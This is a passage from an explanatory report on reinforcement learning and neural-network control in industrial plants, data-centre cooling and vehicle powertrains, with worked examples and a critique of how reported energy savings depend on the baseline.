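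They did this by adjusting two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article on a talk at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Much of the plant already ran on PID loops and advanced process control (APC), which usually means some form of MPC. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the plant's staff recall trying and failing to automate the two valves with the DCS and APC. Changes in the weather kept disturbing the column. Manual loops like these are fairly common. In *AI Enables Industrial Autonomous Operations*, Van der Bijl cites expert estimates that up to 30% of process control loops run in manual mode, though he represents Yokogawa, which sells technology to automate them.

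Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, proposed the trial in 2020, with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The engineers first built a dynamic simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. They checked its commands against their own knowledge of the process and retrained it whenever they could not explain its behaviour or the energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, the controller only recommended settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. The engineers then connected the controller to the valves.

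Even then, fixed rules limited the controller's commands. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS Materials manager who gave the 2026 talk, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." The DCS alarms stayed active, and so did the interlocks, which stop equipment automatically when a measurement crosses a danger limit. An operator could also switch the controller off and return to ordinary DCS operation.

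The first autonomous run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator had to take over, and the column made no off-specification product. Several nervous operators phoned a manager during the run to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The controller works within a band of plus or minus 5% around the target level, which the staff would like to narrow to about 2%.

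Over the following year, the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C and the column's feed changed daily. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. By 2026 it had been in service for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems with the model in that time.

The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. A footnote in Yokogawa (2023), a joint release with ENEOS Materials, limits that figure to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that was a quarter of the column's steam use, for example, the total fell by only 10%. The release doesn't give the share or the number of tonnes saved. Because the comparison is with manual control, it also doesn't show how a new MPC controller built on the same simulator would have performed.

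The controller seems to be frozen between versions, but accounts of its history differ. The 2023 release cites the model's continued use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown as a sign of robustness. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) also reports that the model resumed after a shutdown without retraining. Yokogawa's own later account, however, reports that a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, after the shutdown that followed the 35-day run, with changes based on plant operating data. The accounts may refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the evidence for robustness is weaker, because engineers had improved the model in the meantime.

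Independent measurements of the savings are hard to find. JPT's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls Plant for 35 Days* relies on the two companies' announcement, European Rubber Journal's *ENEOS Materials* attributes its claims to them, and Yokogawa sponsored the 2026 article in Control Global. ENEOS Materials' continued use of the controller is better evidence, because the company would be unlikely to keep it for four years if it regularly upset the column. This supports the claim that the controller works, but does little to establish whether the steam saving was 40% or 15%.

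### How FKDPP learns

The controller uses an algorithm called factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It first appeared in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018). Like Q-learning, FKDPP is model-free and estimates the value of each command. Its name describes three changes that make this approach practical for a plant with few samples, many sensors and several valves.

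Dynamic policy programming makes the policy change gradually. Q-learning always favours the command with the highest current estimate, so one unlucky sample can reverse its choice. Dynamic policy programming penalises each new policy for departing from the previous one. In simplified form, the update is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(u\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(u\mid x)\,e^{\eta\,Q(x,u)},$$

where $\eta$ sets how fast the policy may change. Suppose the policy is split evenly between holding a valve and opening it slightly, and the current estimates of their values are 1 and 2. Q-learning would now prefer opening outright. With $\eta = 0.5$, the probability of opening rises only to about 62%. If the next estimates are 2 and 1, the policy returns to an even split. If opening really is better by 1 every time, ten updates bring its probability above 99%. Random errors therefore tend to cancel, while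 real differences add up.

The kernel has the same role as in a Gaussian process. It lets the algorithm estimate the value of a command from what happened in similar states.

"Factorial" refers to the commands, which the algorithm divides into parts and learns about separately. If each valve has 11 possible positions, two valves have 121 combinations, which an algorithm can easily compare, but thirteen valves have about 35 trillion. In the simplest case, each part is one valve, which leaves 13 × 11 = 143 options. The drawback is that it becomes harder to coordinate valves whose effects depend on each other.

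*Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) presents a successor with a faster kernel approximation. The successor learned a stable policy on a commercial plant simulator without any knowledge of the underlying model. Vinyl acetate is a demanding test because the process is large and interconnected. The plant model in *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) has eight sections, streams that recycle material between them, and 36 malfunction scenarios, including pump failures and heavy rain. The Yokkaichi controller's task was much smaller, since it moved only two valves.

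People still have to design the reward. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara institute, called this design the key to RL and stressed that it must incorporate knowledge of process control.

### Gas plants and refineries

Saudi Aramco has used FKDPP on a larger problem at its Fadhili gas plant. The acid gas removal unit washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with a solution of amines. Steam then drives these gases out of the solution so that the plant can reuse it. Circulating less solution reduces the steam needed to clean it and the power needed to pump it.

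At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, several FKDPP agents entered service in three phases until they controlled the unit's core process, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator and then connected them to the plant's distributed control system. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* reports that the existing safety and interlock functions were left intact. The companies report that the unit uses 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power, with far fewer manual interventions.

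These were initial results. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that a detailed evaluation was still under way, and it gives the percentages without a baseline. A gas plant's steam needs vary with the weather and the composition of the incoming gas. Without knowing which periods Aramco compared, or who was controlling the unit in the earlier one, readers cannot tell how much of the change came from the agents.

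Aramco has also worked on its own RL. *Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Optimization In Process Industry* (Patel, 2026) describes an implementation for a unit that separates natural gas liquids. Producing more takes more energy, and the agent learned this trade-off and how it shifts with the prices of products and utilities. The abstract gives no figure for savings.

ENEOS Corporation, the refining company in the same group as ENEOS Materials, developed its system with a different partner, the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) reports an initial two-day trial on a butadiene extraction unit at the Kawasaki refinery. In later tests, the system monitored 13 key quantities and adjusted nine valves at once, using data from 363 sensors to make its predictions (ENEOS, 2023). Continuous operation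 began in January 2023.

In January 2024, the partners moved on to an atmospheric distillation unit, the part of a refinery that first separates crude oil into fractions. The unit has 930 sensors to monitor and 24 key quantities to control, and the system adjusts 13 valves. The unit is hardest to control when the refinery switches crude oils, because the composition of the feed changes. ENEOS (2024) published a plot of the system keeping a product property close to its target during such a switch.

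Kawasaki is thus a bigger control problem than Yokkaichi, but there is less public evidence for it. ENEOS claims better stability and efficiency than manual operation but gives no percentage for either unit. Its releases also do not specify the learning method or whether the system changes in service. ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both units as regularly operated by AI and also compares them only with manual control.

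In one case, appliedAI's *ProcessRLC Autonomous Control of Complex Systems* (2025), the controller is clearly not frozen. A neural network models the plant, an RL controller learns from that model, and the system updates the model at regular intervals as conditions change. Operators can also change the objectives while the system is running by changing the reward. This is not self-optimisation by the Paderborn definition, because a person makes the change. The reported results are a 60% reduction in an error measure for control quality and a fall in manual control from 20 days to less than one. Outsiders cannot check these results because appliedAI does not name the plant, define the error measure or describe the previous controller.

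### Cooling with a proper control group

Cooling is easier to study than distillation because meters record the electricity used, and an operator can often switch between two controllers from one day to the next without spoiling a product.

The first famous claim in this field came from Google, which reported in 2016 that machine learning had cut the energy used for data-centre cooling by up to 40%. That system only made recommendations, which staff found laborious to check and carry out. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes its successor, which controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system chose the best combination that met its safety constraints. It ruled out actions whose predicted effects were uncertain, and a local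 control system checked every instruction again on arrival. DeepMind reported average savings of around 30% after a few months. The announcement did not explain how DeepMind allowed for changes in weather and server load, so neither figure is much use as evidence today.

*Data Center Cooling Using Model-Predictive Control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller for the air side of cooling in a large data centre. The controller learned a model from a few hours of exploration, then regulated temperature and airflow on a server floor more efficiently than the existing PID controllers.

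The most informative trial came later, when Luo, Paduraru and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and Trane adapted Google's method to a university campus and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic (*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). At each site, chillers cool water that circulates through the buildings, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. Trane had supplied the existing controls, hand-written rules that determined which machines ran and at what setpoints.

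Every five minutes, the learned controller reads 50 measurements and sets 12 commands. It does not have a policy network. It generates up to 100,000 permitted combinations of commands and asks a group of neural networks to predict the energy use and the constrained measurements for each one. The networks have the same design but different starting weights, so their disagreement indicates how uncertain the prediction is. If $\mu$ is the average prediction and $\sigma$ the spread, the controller discards any combination for which

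$$\mu_c + \alpha\sigma_c > c_{\max},$$

where $c$ is a constrained measurement and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. Among the rest, it normally chooses the lowest $\mu_E + \alpha\sigma_E$, where $E$ is the energy use. With $\alpha = 1$, a setting predicted to draw 400 kW with a spread of 5 beats one predicted to draw 390 kW with a spread of 20. Some of the time the controller explores, and then it favours the uncertain setting because it can learn more from it. Engineers retrained the networks every day on all the data so far, so this controller did change in service.

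Trane's rules had made the same choices so consistently that networks trained on the old data learned to ignore the commands and predict energy use from conditions such as the weather. Their average error looked fine, but they were useless for choosing commands. Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one command at a time and checking whether the prediction moved in the direction cooling engineers expected. They eventually discarded the old data, though there was about ten times as much of it, and trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation.

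People also had to supply a lot of knowledge. The controller had to satisfy 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on the measurements. Some of these contradicted each other until the engineers and building managers resolved the conflicts. A hand-written rule still determined how many chillers to run, because that decision affects the plant for hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

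The learned controller and Trane's rules alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues left out the two hours after every switch, grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers only within the same group. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and stayed within its constraints about as often as Trane's rules did. Those rules were a strong baseline because engineers had tuned them before the trial.

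The average saving depends on the weather, because the savings were larger in cool conditions and at low load. Suppose a controller saves 15% in cool hours and 5% in hot ones. With the same controller, a site with 60% cool hours would average 11%, and one with 40% would average 9%. Three months of results from between seasons are therefore not enough to determine what either site would save over a whole year.

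The measured savings also grew during the experiment. DeepMind had presented a similar trend at Google as evidence that such systems improve with data, but Luo and colleagues suggested three possible causes: better models, software fixes during the trial, and autumn weather that left more room for savings. The trial was too short to separate their effects.

### Data centres in 2025 and 2026

More recent deployments are larger, but their public descriptions are less complete. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that cooling takes 30–40% of the energy in a typical data centre. Its controller uses offline RL, which means it learns from existing records, and then commands the air-cooling units directly. In 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, Zhan and colleagues measured savings of 14–21% in cooling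 energy, with no violation of safety or operating limits. This result is encouraging, given that offline RL handles conditions missing from the records poorly.

Meta instead used a physics simulator to train its controller, which sets how much air the supply fans deliver. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes the method. Training starts from recorded conditions, tries many airflow settings in the simulator, and teaches a policy network to reproduce the best ones. Engineers use a similar method to copy a slow MPC controller into a fast network. A pilot that began in 2021 in one data-centre region reduced the supply fans' energy use by 20% on average and water use by 4%, while temperatures stayed within specification. Meta compared the new airflow setpoint with that of its original building management system.

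The 20% saving applies only to the fans. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of the airflow, so cutting airflow by about 7% could produce it. The saving is still worthwhile across many buildings, and Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) reports that the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centres. Most of its newest AI data centres use liquid cooling, which the pilot didn't cover.

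In liquid-cooled data centers, thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds when a large AI job starts. A PID loop that measures the coolant temperature reacts three to five minutes late, so operators keep the coolant colder than necessary. Phaidra sells an RL agent that monitors the power drawn by the server racks and changes the coolant setpoints before the heat arrives. Phaidra (2026) reports that temperature overshoots in tests on live clusters, including some at the cloud company CoreWeave, were 75–80% smaller than with well-tuned PID control. CoreWeave is now extending the agents across its liquid-cooled fleet.

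Those percentages describe temperature spikes, not energy use. Energy savings would come later, if operators trust the agent enough to run the coolant warmer. The agent also has an advantage in this comparison that is unrelated to learning, because it receives rack power data and the PID loop does not.

Smaller operators are buying such systems too. FLUIX AI (2026) announced that the TenHats data centre had signed a contract for FLUIX's system to continue controlling the cooling around the clock, within limits approved by the operators. The system combines deep RL with models based on physics and on the actions of human staff.

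A buyer can't rank these products by their percentage savings. If fans use a fifth of cooling energy, a 20% cut in fan energy saves only 4% of cooling energy, well below the 9% that Luo and colleagues measured for a whole chiller plant. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported double-digit savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve.

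### Do language models write setpoints?

Many vendors now call their controllers AI agents, a term also used for language models that plan tasks and operate software. At Fadhili and in CoreWeave's clusters, the agents are RL policies that turn measurements into commands. Phaidra sells a separate AI assistant for data-centre operators and technicians.

In a talk after the 2023 agreement at Yokkaichi, Van der Bijl called generative AI "far less applicable" to process control than RL. Language models have improved a lot since then, and researchers have begun to test them on the task. *LC-Opt* (2025) offers a simulated liquid-cooling system for comparing RL with "agentic AI". Its developers plan to test controllers next on a small physical rig, then in "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where the system logs the controller's commands without carrying them out, and finally in live control.

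The companies in this section that have disclosed how their systems choose setpoints use RL or a neural network that predicts the effects of commands. It is unclear whether a language model already writes setpoints in any running plant.

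## What does learned control do inside a vehicle's powertrain?

A car's powertrain turns stored energy into motion. It includes the battery or fuel tank, the motors or engine, and the gears that connect them to the wheels. Engineers have used neural networks for decades to help develop powertrain software. They let a network choose the commands much more rarely, and the best-documented examples are research projects. One obstacle is the computer that would have to run the network.

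### What fits on an ECU

A controller in a car often has 10 milliseconds to choose a command, whereas the cooling controller in the DeepMind and Trane trial had five minutes to compare up to 100,000 combinations of commands. Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli (2019), in *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC using Neural Networks*, worked with an automotive-grade ECU from Infineon's AURIX family. It has a 200 MHz processor and 4 MB of permanent memory, of which only about 1 MB was free for their controller. The controller needed to produce at least 50 new commands a second, and preferably 100. At 100, the ECU has 2 million clock cycles for each command, a number that a laptop processor completes in less than a millisecond.

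Ordinary MPC is hard to run within these limits. Even after Zhang and colleagues capped a fast solver at 23 iterations, it took 18.7 ms per command on this ECU, which is barely fast enough for 50 commands a second and far too slow for 100. The usual alternative is to solve the problem in advance and store the answers, but they take up too much memory. The stored solution for a single driving speed took 47.5 KB. Storing one for every whole metre per second from 2 to 25 took 1.14 MB, more than the space available. With steps of a quarter of a metre per second, the total was 4.56 MB, more than the ECU's entire permanent memory.

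An ECU's software must also be deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same command, so that engineers can reproduce a fault that a driver reports. A frozen neural network is deterministic, and its constant running time helps it meet the deadline. An RL agent is not deterministic if it still tries random commands or changes its weights as the car drives.

### Virtual sensors and calibration

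The least direct use of learning leaves the commands to conventional software. A virtual sensor estimates a quantity that the car doesn't measure, such as the temperature of a motor's spinning rotor or the nitrogen oxides in the exhaust. A simple one for the rotor could update its estimate $\hat T$ every second from the heat lost in the motor, $P_{\text{loss}}$, and the coolant temperature $T_{\text{cool}}$:

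$$\hat T_{k+1} = \hat T_k + a\,P_{\text{loss},k} - b\,(\hat T_k - T_{\text{cool}}).$$

Engineers would fit a temporary sensor to the rotor of a motor on a test bench, record the rotor's temperature over many load patterns, and choose $a$ and $b$ so that the formula matches the measurements. A neural network can replace this formula or correct its errors, and the production car then needs no rotor sensor.

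A virtual sensor's errors still affect the motor, even though the sensor gives no commands. Suppose the losses heat the rotor by 1 °C per second, the coolant is at 60 °C and the true value of $b$ is 0.01. The rotor settles at 160 °C. If the fitted $b$ is 10% too high, the estimate settles at 151 °C, and an ECU that uses this estimate to limit torque will let the motor run 9 °C hotter than its designers intended.

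Calibration means filling in the many tables and constants in an ECU's software. An engine's best settings vary with its speed and load, and testing every combination on a bench takes too long. Engineers can instead measure a limited number of points, fit a model to them and search the model for good settings, which they then check on the engine. Any learning ends before the car leaves the factory, and the ECU may contain only an ordinary table.

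Automated search can also tune an existing controller. Researchers at the University of Birmingham used one such method on the controller that recirculates exhaust gas in a diesel engine. The search tries many settings at once and moves them towards the best found so far. It reduced overshoot by at least 59.9% and settling time by at least 35.4% compared with the baseline settings, and the researchers reproduced the improvement on a real engine. These figures measure how well the controller follows its target, not how much fuel it saves.

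Carmakers had been applying neural networks to calibration, emission prediction and virtual sensors for decades when *The Artificial Intelligence Application Strategy in Powertrain and Machine Control* (Ge and Jackson, 2015) reviewed the field. Most of this work aimed to make development and validation cheaper, and Ge and Jackson considered the benefits real but "far from disruptive". Carmakers calibrate engines for the cars they sell, so production cars have presumably long used settings chosen with the help of learned models. It is harder to tell which cars carry a learned virtual sensor, because a carmaker can develop one without putting it into production and has little reason to tell buyers how the software estimates a temperature. Learned controllers are further behind, and none of those described below was in a car on sale.

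### BMW's torque split

BMW has tested an RL agent that divides torque between the front and rear motors of an electric i4. The driver's pedal sets the total torque. Benjamin Schläpfer, an AI engineer in BMW's powertrain research department, described the project in December 2025 in the magazine of dSPACE, a supplier whose software the project used.

A simplified example shows why the torque split between motors matters. Suppose a running motor loses 300 W regardless of load, plus $0.04\,T^2$ watts at a torque of $T$ newton-metres, and an idle motor loses nothing. If the driver wants 100 Nm, one motor alone loses 700 W, while two motors at 50 Nm each lose 800 W in total. At 200 Nm, one motor loses 1,900 W, while two sharing the torque equally lose only 1,400 W in total. In a real car, the best split also depends on temperatures, battery voltage and how much the tyres slip.

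The agent therefore receives the car's speed, the requested torque, the battery voltage, the steering angle and several motor temperatures, among other signals. Its command is a single percentage, which it updates 100 times a second. The reward is minus the electrical power going into the motors:

$$r_k = -P_{\text{el},k}.$$

The same formula works when the car brakes, because the motors then return power to the battery, making $P_{\text{el}}$ negative and the reward positive. Because RL also counts future rewards, the agent could in principle choose a slightly worse split now to keep a motor at an efficient temperature later.

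The engineers didn't reward the agent directly for low losses because it could have learned to exploit errors in how the losses are calculated. The loss is the electrical power minus the mechanical power, which depends on the torque at the wheels. Production cars calculate this torque from a model instead of measuring it.

An error in a motor model can lead a learned controller to choose the less efficient motor. Suppose the car needs 20 kW of mechanical power, which the front motor would draw 22.0 kW to supply and the rear motor 22.2 kW. If the model overestimates the rear motor's torque by 2%, that motor's calculated output is 20.4 kW and its calculated loss is 1.8 kW, compared with 2.0 kW for the front motor. An agent rewarded for low calculated losses would pick the rear motor and waste 200 W, while one rewarded for low measured power would pick the front motor. The measured power also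 reflects losses in the tyres, because a slipping wheel takes more power to move the car at the same speed.

This reward is still reliable only if every split delivers the torque the driver asked for. A motor that delivers 2% less torque than commanded also draws less power, so the agent could learn to favor it even if it is no more efficient. A comparison over the same drive at the same speeds would reveal this error, because the car would need a higher torque command to hold those speeds.

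The engineers drove the car under a wide range of conditions and stored every state, command and reward. They trained the agent on this data with off-policy algorithms, which can learn from commands given by a different controller. The log contained many different splits for the same state, so the agent could compare how much power each split used. Trane's cooling records lacked this variety.

The engineers put the trained agent back into the car and compared it with BMW's existing strategy at various operating points. It saved a low single-digit percentage of energy, depending on the point. At some points it had learned nearly the same split as the existing strategy, which suggests that BMW's engineers had already found the best one. The saving over a whole drive depends on how often the car is at the points where the agent does better. If the agent saves 3% at points that account for a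 third of the energy and nothing elsewhere, the total saving is 1%.

That is still attractive because it needs no new hardware in the powertrain. The test car did carry an extra computer, a small Linux machine with an ARM processor, which ran the agent in Python and read from and wrote to the memory of the drive's ECU. This setup let the engineers reuse existing RL programs and send the recorded data to larger computers for training. The road test therefore measured the agent's savings but did not show that the agent could run on the ECU itself.

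Schläpfer sees two ways to bring this work into production. BMW's engineers could study what the agent has learned and use it to improve the conventional strategy, without putting a network in the car. Or they could put the finished agent on the ECU as a fixed function from states to commands. It would then be as deterministic as the ECU's other software, and BMW could validate it before sale like any other fixed controller.

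A table of the agent's choices would be just as predictable, but it would quickly become too big. With 20 values each for speed, torque, voltage, steering angle and one temperature, it would need 3.2 million entries. Even at one byte per entry, the table would take up about three times the space Zhang and colleagues had on their ECU. A small network can cover the same inputs with far fewer numbers.

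### Splitting power in a hybrid

A hybrid has to divide power between a battery and an engine, and this makes planning ahead much more important. Battery energy used on the motorway is not available in the town at the end of the trip. In a series hybrid, where the engine only drives a generator, the two sources together must meet the demand at every moment:

$$P_{\text{demand}} = P_{\text{battery}} + P_{\text{generator}}.$$

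The simplest controllers use rules. They run the car on the battery when the battery's charge is high, run the engine at its rated power when the charge is low, and combine the two in between. Such rules are easy to understand and run quickly, but *Recent Progress in Energy Management of Connected Hybrid Electric Vehicles* (Hua, Shuai and colleagues, 2023) notes that they need extensive calibration and adapt poorly to different driving conditions. Model predictive control (MPC) can plan ahead, but battery ageing and the driver's behaviour are hard to include in its model.

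If the whole trip is known, dynamic programming can calculate the best split for every second of it. It starts at the end and works backwards. Let $V_k(s)$ be the lowest possible cost from second $k$ to the end of the trip when the battery charge is $s$. Then

$$V_k(s) = \min_u \left[c_k(s,u) + V_{k+1}(s')\right],$$

where $u$ is the generator command, $c_k$ the cost of that second, mainly fuel, and $s'$ the charge one second later. Suppose the trip ends with a long descent that recharges the battery. The calculation reaches the descent first and finds that an almost empty battery is fine at the top. It then uses this result to plan the climb, where it spends the battery's energy to save fuel.

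For a 30-minute trip with 100 levels of charge and 20 possible commands, this takes 3.6 million evaluations, which is easy for a PC. A more detailed model of the car would need many more. The bigger problem is that dynamic programming needs the exact speed and slope for every second of the trip, which no driver knows in advance. It is therefore mainly a benchmark that shows, after the trip, the best any controller could have done. RL instead learns from many trips what a given battery charge is usually worth, and its value function replaces $V$.

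Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge implementation and transfer with an adaptive learning network*, combined the two approaches. Their car was a plug-in hybrid with a 0.65-litre engine driving a 36.6 kW generator, a 125 kW motor and a 22 kWh battery. They used dynamic programming to find the best commands for the WLTC, the driving cycle used in vehicle certification, and trained a network of if-then rules to imitate those commands using only the battery charge and the power demand. They then added an RL agent that adjusts the power demand before it reaches the network, to keep the network within the range its training covered well when the driving is unfamiliar.

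They scored the controllers by "control utility", which is the energy the car needs divided by the sum of that energy, the losses and a penalty for running down the battery:

$$U = \frac{E_{\text{demand}}}{E_{\text{demand}} + E_{\text{losses}} + \text{penalty}}.$$

On RTS-95, a more aggressive cycle, the combined controller eventually reached a utility 38% higher than the rule network alone and close to the dynamic-programming result. An RL agent without the rule network reached the same utility but started from a worse one. On five further cycles, which a program generated to resemble real driving, the combined controller's largest advantage over the rule network alone was 138%. Its advantage over RL alone on that cycle was 5.2%.

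The 138% is an increase in utility, which can rise even when a controller saves no energy. Suppose a trip needs 10 units of energy, the losses are 10 and the penalty is 30. The utility is 10/50, or 0.2. A controller with the same losses but no penalty has a utility of 10/20, or 0.5, which is 150% higher. The penalty can also lower the utility of a controller that burns less fuel. On the WLTC, the rule network burned 2.8% less fuel than the dynamic-programming benchmark, but its utility was 3.4% lower because it left less charge in the battery.

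Other work in Birmingham addresses Q-learning's tendency to overestimate the value of commands in this task, which arises because it takes the highest of several uncertain estimates. If two generator commands are both worth −10, but the current estimates are −9 and −11, it uses −9. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the command with one set of estimates and taking its value from a second set. The University of Birmingham reports that the method saved more than 4% of energy in selected driving conditions. Hua (2025), in *Multi-scale energy management for multi-mode hybrid vehicles using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained several estimators and used their lowest value, which cut the measured bias from 1.18 to about 0.0005.

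### From simulated cars to real ones

Almost all of these hybrid results come from simulated cars. In a software-in-the-loop test, the controller and the car are both programs on an ordinary computer. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the controller runs in real time on physical hardware and exchanges signals with a simulated car. Zhou and colleagues ran both kinds of test, and in the hardware test the signals travelled over a CAN bus, the wiring that ECUs use to exchange messages. This can reveal delays and communication faults that a software test would miss. But their real-time computer had a 2.5 GHz Intel processor and 4 GB of memory, so the test couldn't show whether the controller would fit on an ECU.

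Both kinds of test still simulate the car's physics. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Analysis of AI-based Energy Management in Electric Vehicles*, used simulation because they considered road tests too slow and expensive. Their simulated battery stays at 25 °C and never ages, and their engine does not warm up. Training on such a car gives an RL agent no opportunity to learn how to handle a cold morning with an old battery.

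The next table includes one result that Hu and colleagues quote from earlier work by Xu and colleagues, who compared Q-learning with two conventional controllers. One followed fixed logic, and the other used equivalent consumption minimisation, which converts battery energy into an equivalent amount of fuel and, at each moment, picks the split between engine and battery power that uses the least fuel in total.

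| Work | Where the test took place | Compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, quoted by Hu and colleagues | Simulated hybrid | Fixed logic | 8.89% better fuel economy |
| Same | Simulated hybrid | Equivalent consumption minimisation | 0.88% better fuel economy |
| Hua | Software- and hardware-in-the-loop | Rule-based control | Up to 23.54% less energy |
| Hua | Software- and hardware-in-the-loop | A single RL agent | Up to 4% less energy |
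| Zhou and colleagues | Hardware-in-the-loop, generated driving cycles | Rule network without RL | Up to 138% higher control utility |
| BMW, in dSPACE's magazine | Real electric car | BMW's existing torque split | Low single-digit percentage less energy |

Papers in this literature often use the terms "real-world driving" and "real-world conditions", usually to mean that the speed profile was recorded on a real road, though the car following it may be simulated. BMW's energy saving is the only one in the table measured in a physical car, and it is much smaller than the gains over simple rules. But BMW's car is electric, with two motors and no engine to manage, so we can't use this gap to estimate how much a hybrid's simulated saving would shrink on the road.

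### Putting MPC on the car's own computer

A neural network can also replace an MPC controller that is too slow to run in the car. *Deep Neural Network NMPC for Computationally Tractable Optimal Power Management* (2024) does this for a hybrid's power split. The full MPC controller took 18.32 ms per command on average, well over the 10 ms that the paper gives as the production standard. The network that imitates it took 0.068 ms on average and at most 0.072 ms. A rule-based controller was only slightly faster, at 0.055 ms. These times come from a MicroAutoBox III, a computer for testing prototype controllers, with a processor of up to 1.5 GHz.

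Zhang and colleagues ran their network on the 200 MHz AURIX ECU. Schoellig and colleagues cite this work as the automotive example among the few hardware applications of approximate MPC. The network controls the chassis, not the powertrain, but the computing problem is the same. It uses 19 numbers, including the car's speed, its rotation and the driver's steering, to calculate a sideways force and two turning moments that keep the car on its intended path. It plans three steps ahead.

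The network is tiny, with a depth of three layers and a width of 15 units. Zhang and colleagues started with a width of 5 and added 5 more units each time training failed to meet their accuracy target. A second network, only 5 units wide, checks the first while the car is driving. It uses a property of convex optimisation problems, the class to which this MPC problem belongs. Each has a companion, called the dual problem, and any valid solution to the dual gives a lower limit on the best possible cost. If $p$ is the cost of the first network's plan, $d$ the limit from the second and $J^*$ the true optimum, then

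$$d \le J^* \le p.$$

The plan's objective value is therefore at most $p-d$ above the optimum, and the ECU can calculate $p-d$ without solving the MPC problem. For example, if $p$ is 10.5 and $d$ is 10.1, the plan's objective value is within 0.4 of the optimum. The ECU uses the plan if its commands are within their limits and $p-d$ is no more than 4. Otherwise, it switches to a backup controller, such as a cautiously tuned PID loop.

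The theory behind the training method guarantees, with very high confidence, that the backup is needed in at most 10% of cases. In a million random test cases, the difference exceeded the limit about 0.001% of the time. Both figures depend on the car meeting situations in the same proportions as the random samples, which may not happen in real driving. The check at each step doesn't depend on this, but it does rely on the MPC controller's model of the car.

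On the ECU, the method took an average of 1.8 ms per command and used 114 KB of memory, while the solver took 18.7 ms and used 322 KB. Zhang and colleagues could measure only average times on this hardware, but a carmaker would also need to know the longest time a command could take.

The controller was then installed in a converted 2013 Hyundai Genesis. At a Hyundai-Kia test track in California, a robot made one lane change lasting about 12 seconds while the car accelerated from 3 to 21.5 m/s. The backup controller was never needed. The network's plans were on average 1.1% worse than the optimum, which is still close to optimal but more than 300 times the gap of about 0.003% in the random simulated cases.

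## How much of the reported gain comes from learning?

The learned controller at Yokkaichi cut part of a distillation column's steam use by 40%, while BMW's agent cut an electric car's energy use by a low single-digit percentage. These gains can't be compared directly because the companies used different baselines. ENEOS Materials compared its controller with operators adjusting valves by hand, and BMW compared its agent with a strategy that engineers had already optimised.

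### One controller, two percentages

Suppose a column uses 10 tonnes of steam an hour when operators run it by hand. A well-tuned MPC controller would use 6.5 tonnes, and a learned controller uses 6.0. The owner can report the learned controller's saving in two ways:

$$\frac{10-6.0}{10}=40\%, \qquad \frac{6.5-6.0}{6.5}\approx 7.7\%.$$

Both figures are correct. An owner deciding whether to stop running the column by hand should use the first, and one choosing between MPC and a learned controller should use the second. Of the 4 tonnes saved, 3.5 come from automating the valves and 0.5, an eighth of the total, comes from learning.

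Nobody has published how much MPC would have saved at Yokkaichi. If MPC could not run that column, as the staff's failed attempts suggest, the whole saving is due to the learned controller, but if it could have done so with a model from Yokogawa's simulator, only part of the saving is due to learning.

The ENEOS and BMW figures fit the expected pattern, in which gains shrink as the baseline improves, but they are weak evidence for it. An electric drivetrain wastes little energy, so even a perfect torque split could not save 40%. A better test would compare one controller with different baselines on the same machine. Xu and colleagues came close to this with their simulated hybrid, where Q-learning's advantage fell from 8.89% over fixed logic to 0.88% over a controller that minimised fuel use from moment to moment.

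The cooling trials by DeepMind and Trane fall in between, with savings of 9% and 13% over rules that engineers had already tuned. Luo and colleagues expect their controller to save more at an average chiller plant, where nobody has tuned the rules. They are probably right, but the owner of such a plant could get part of the extra saving by tuning the rules, without a learned controller.

The baseline also limits how much learning can save. If a conventional controller uses only 2% more energy than the best possible controller, learning can save at most about 2%.

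### Savings that are partly measurement error

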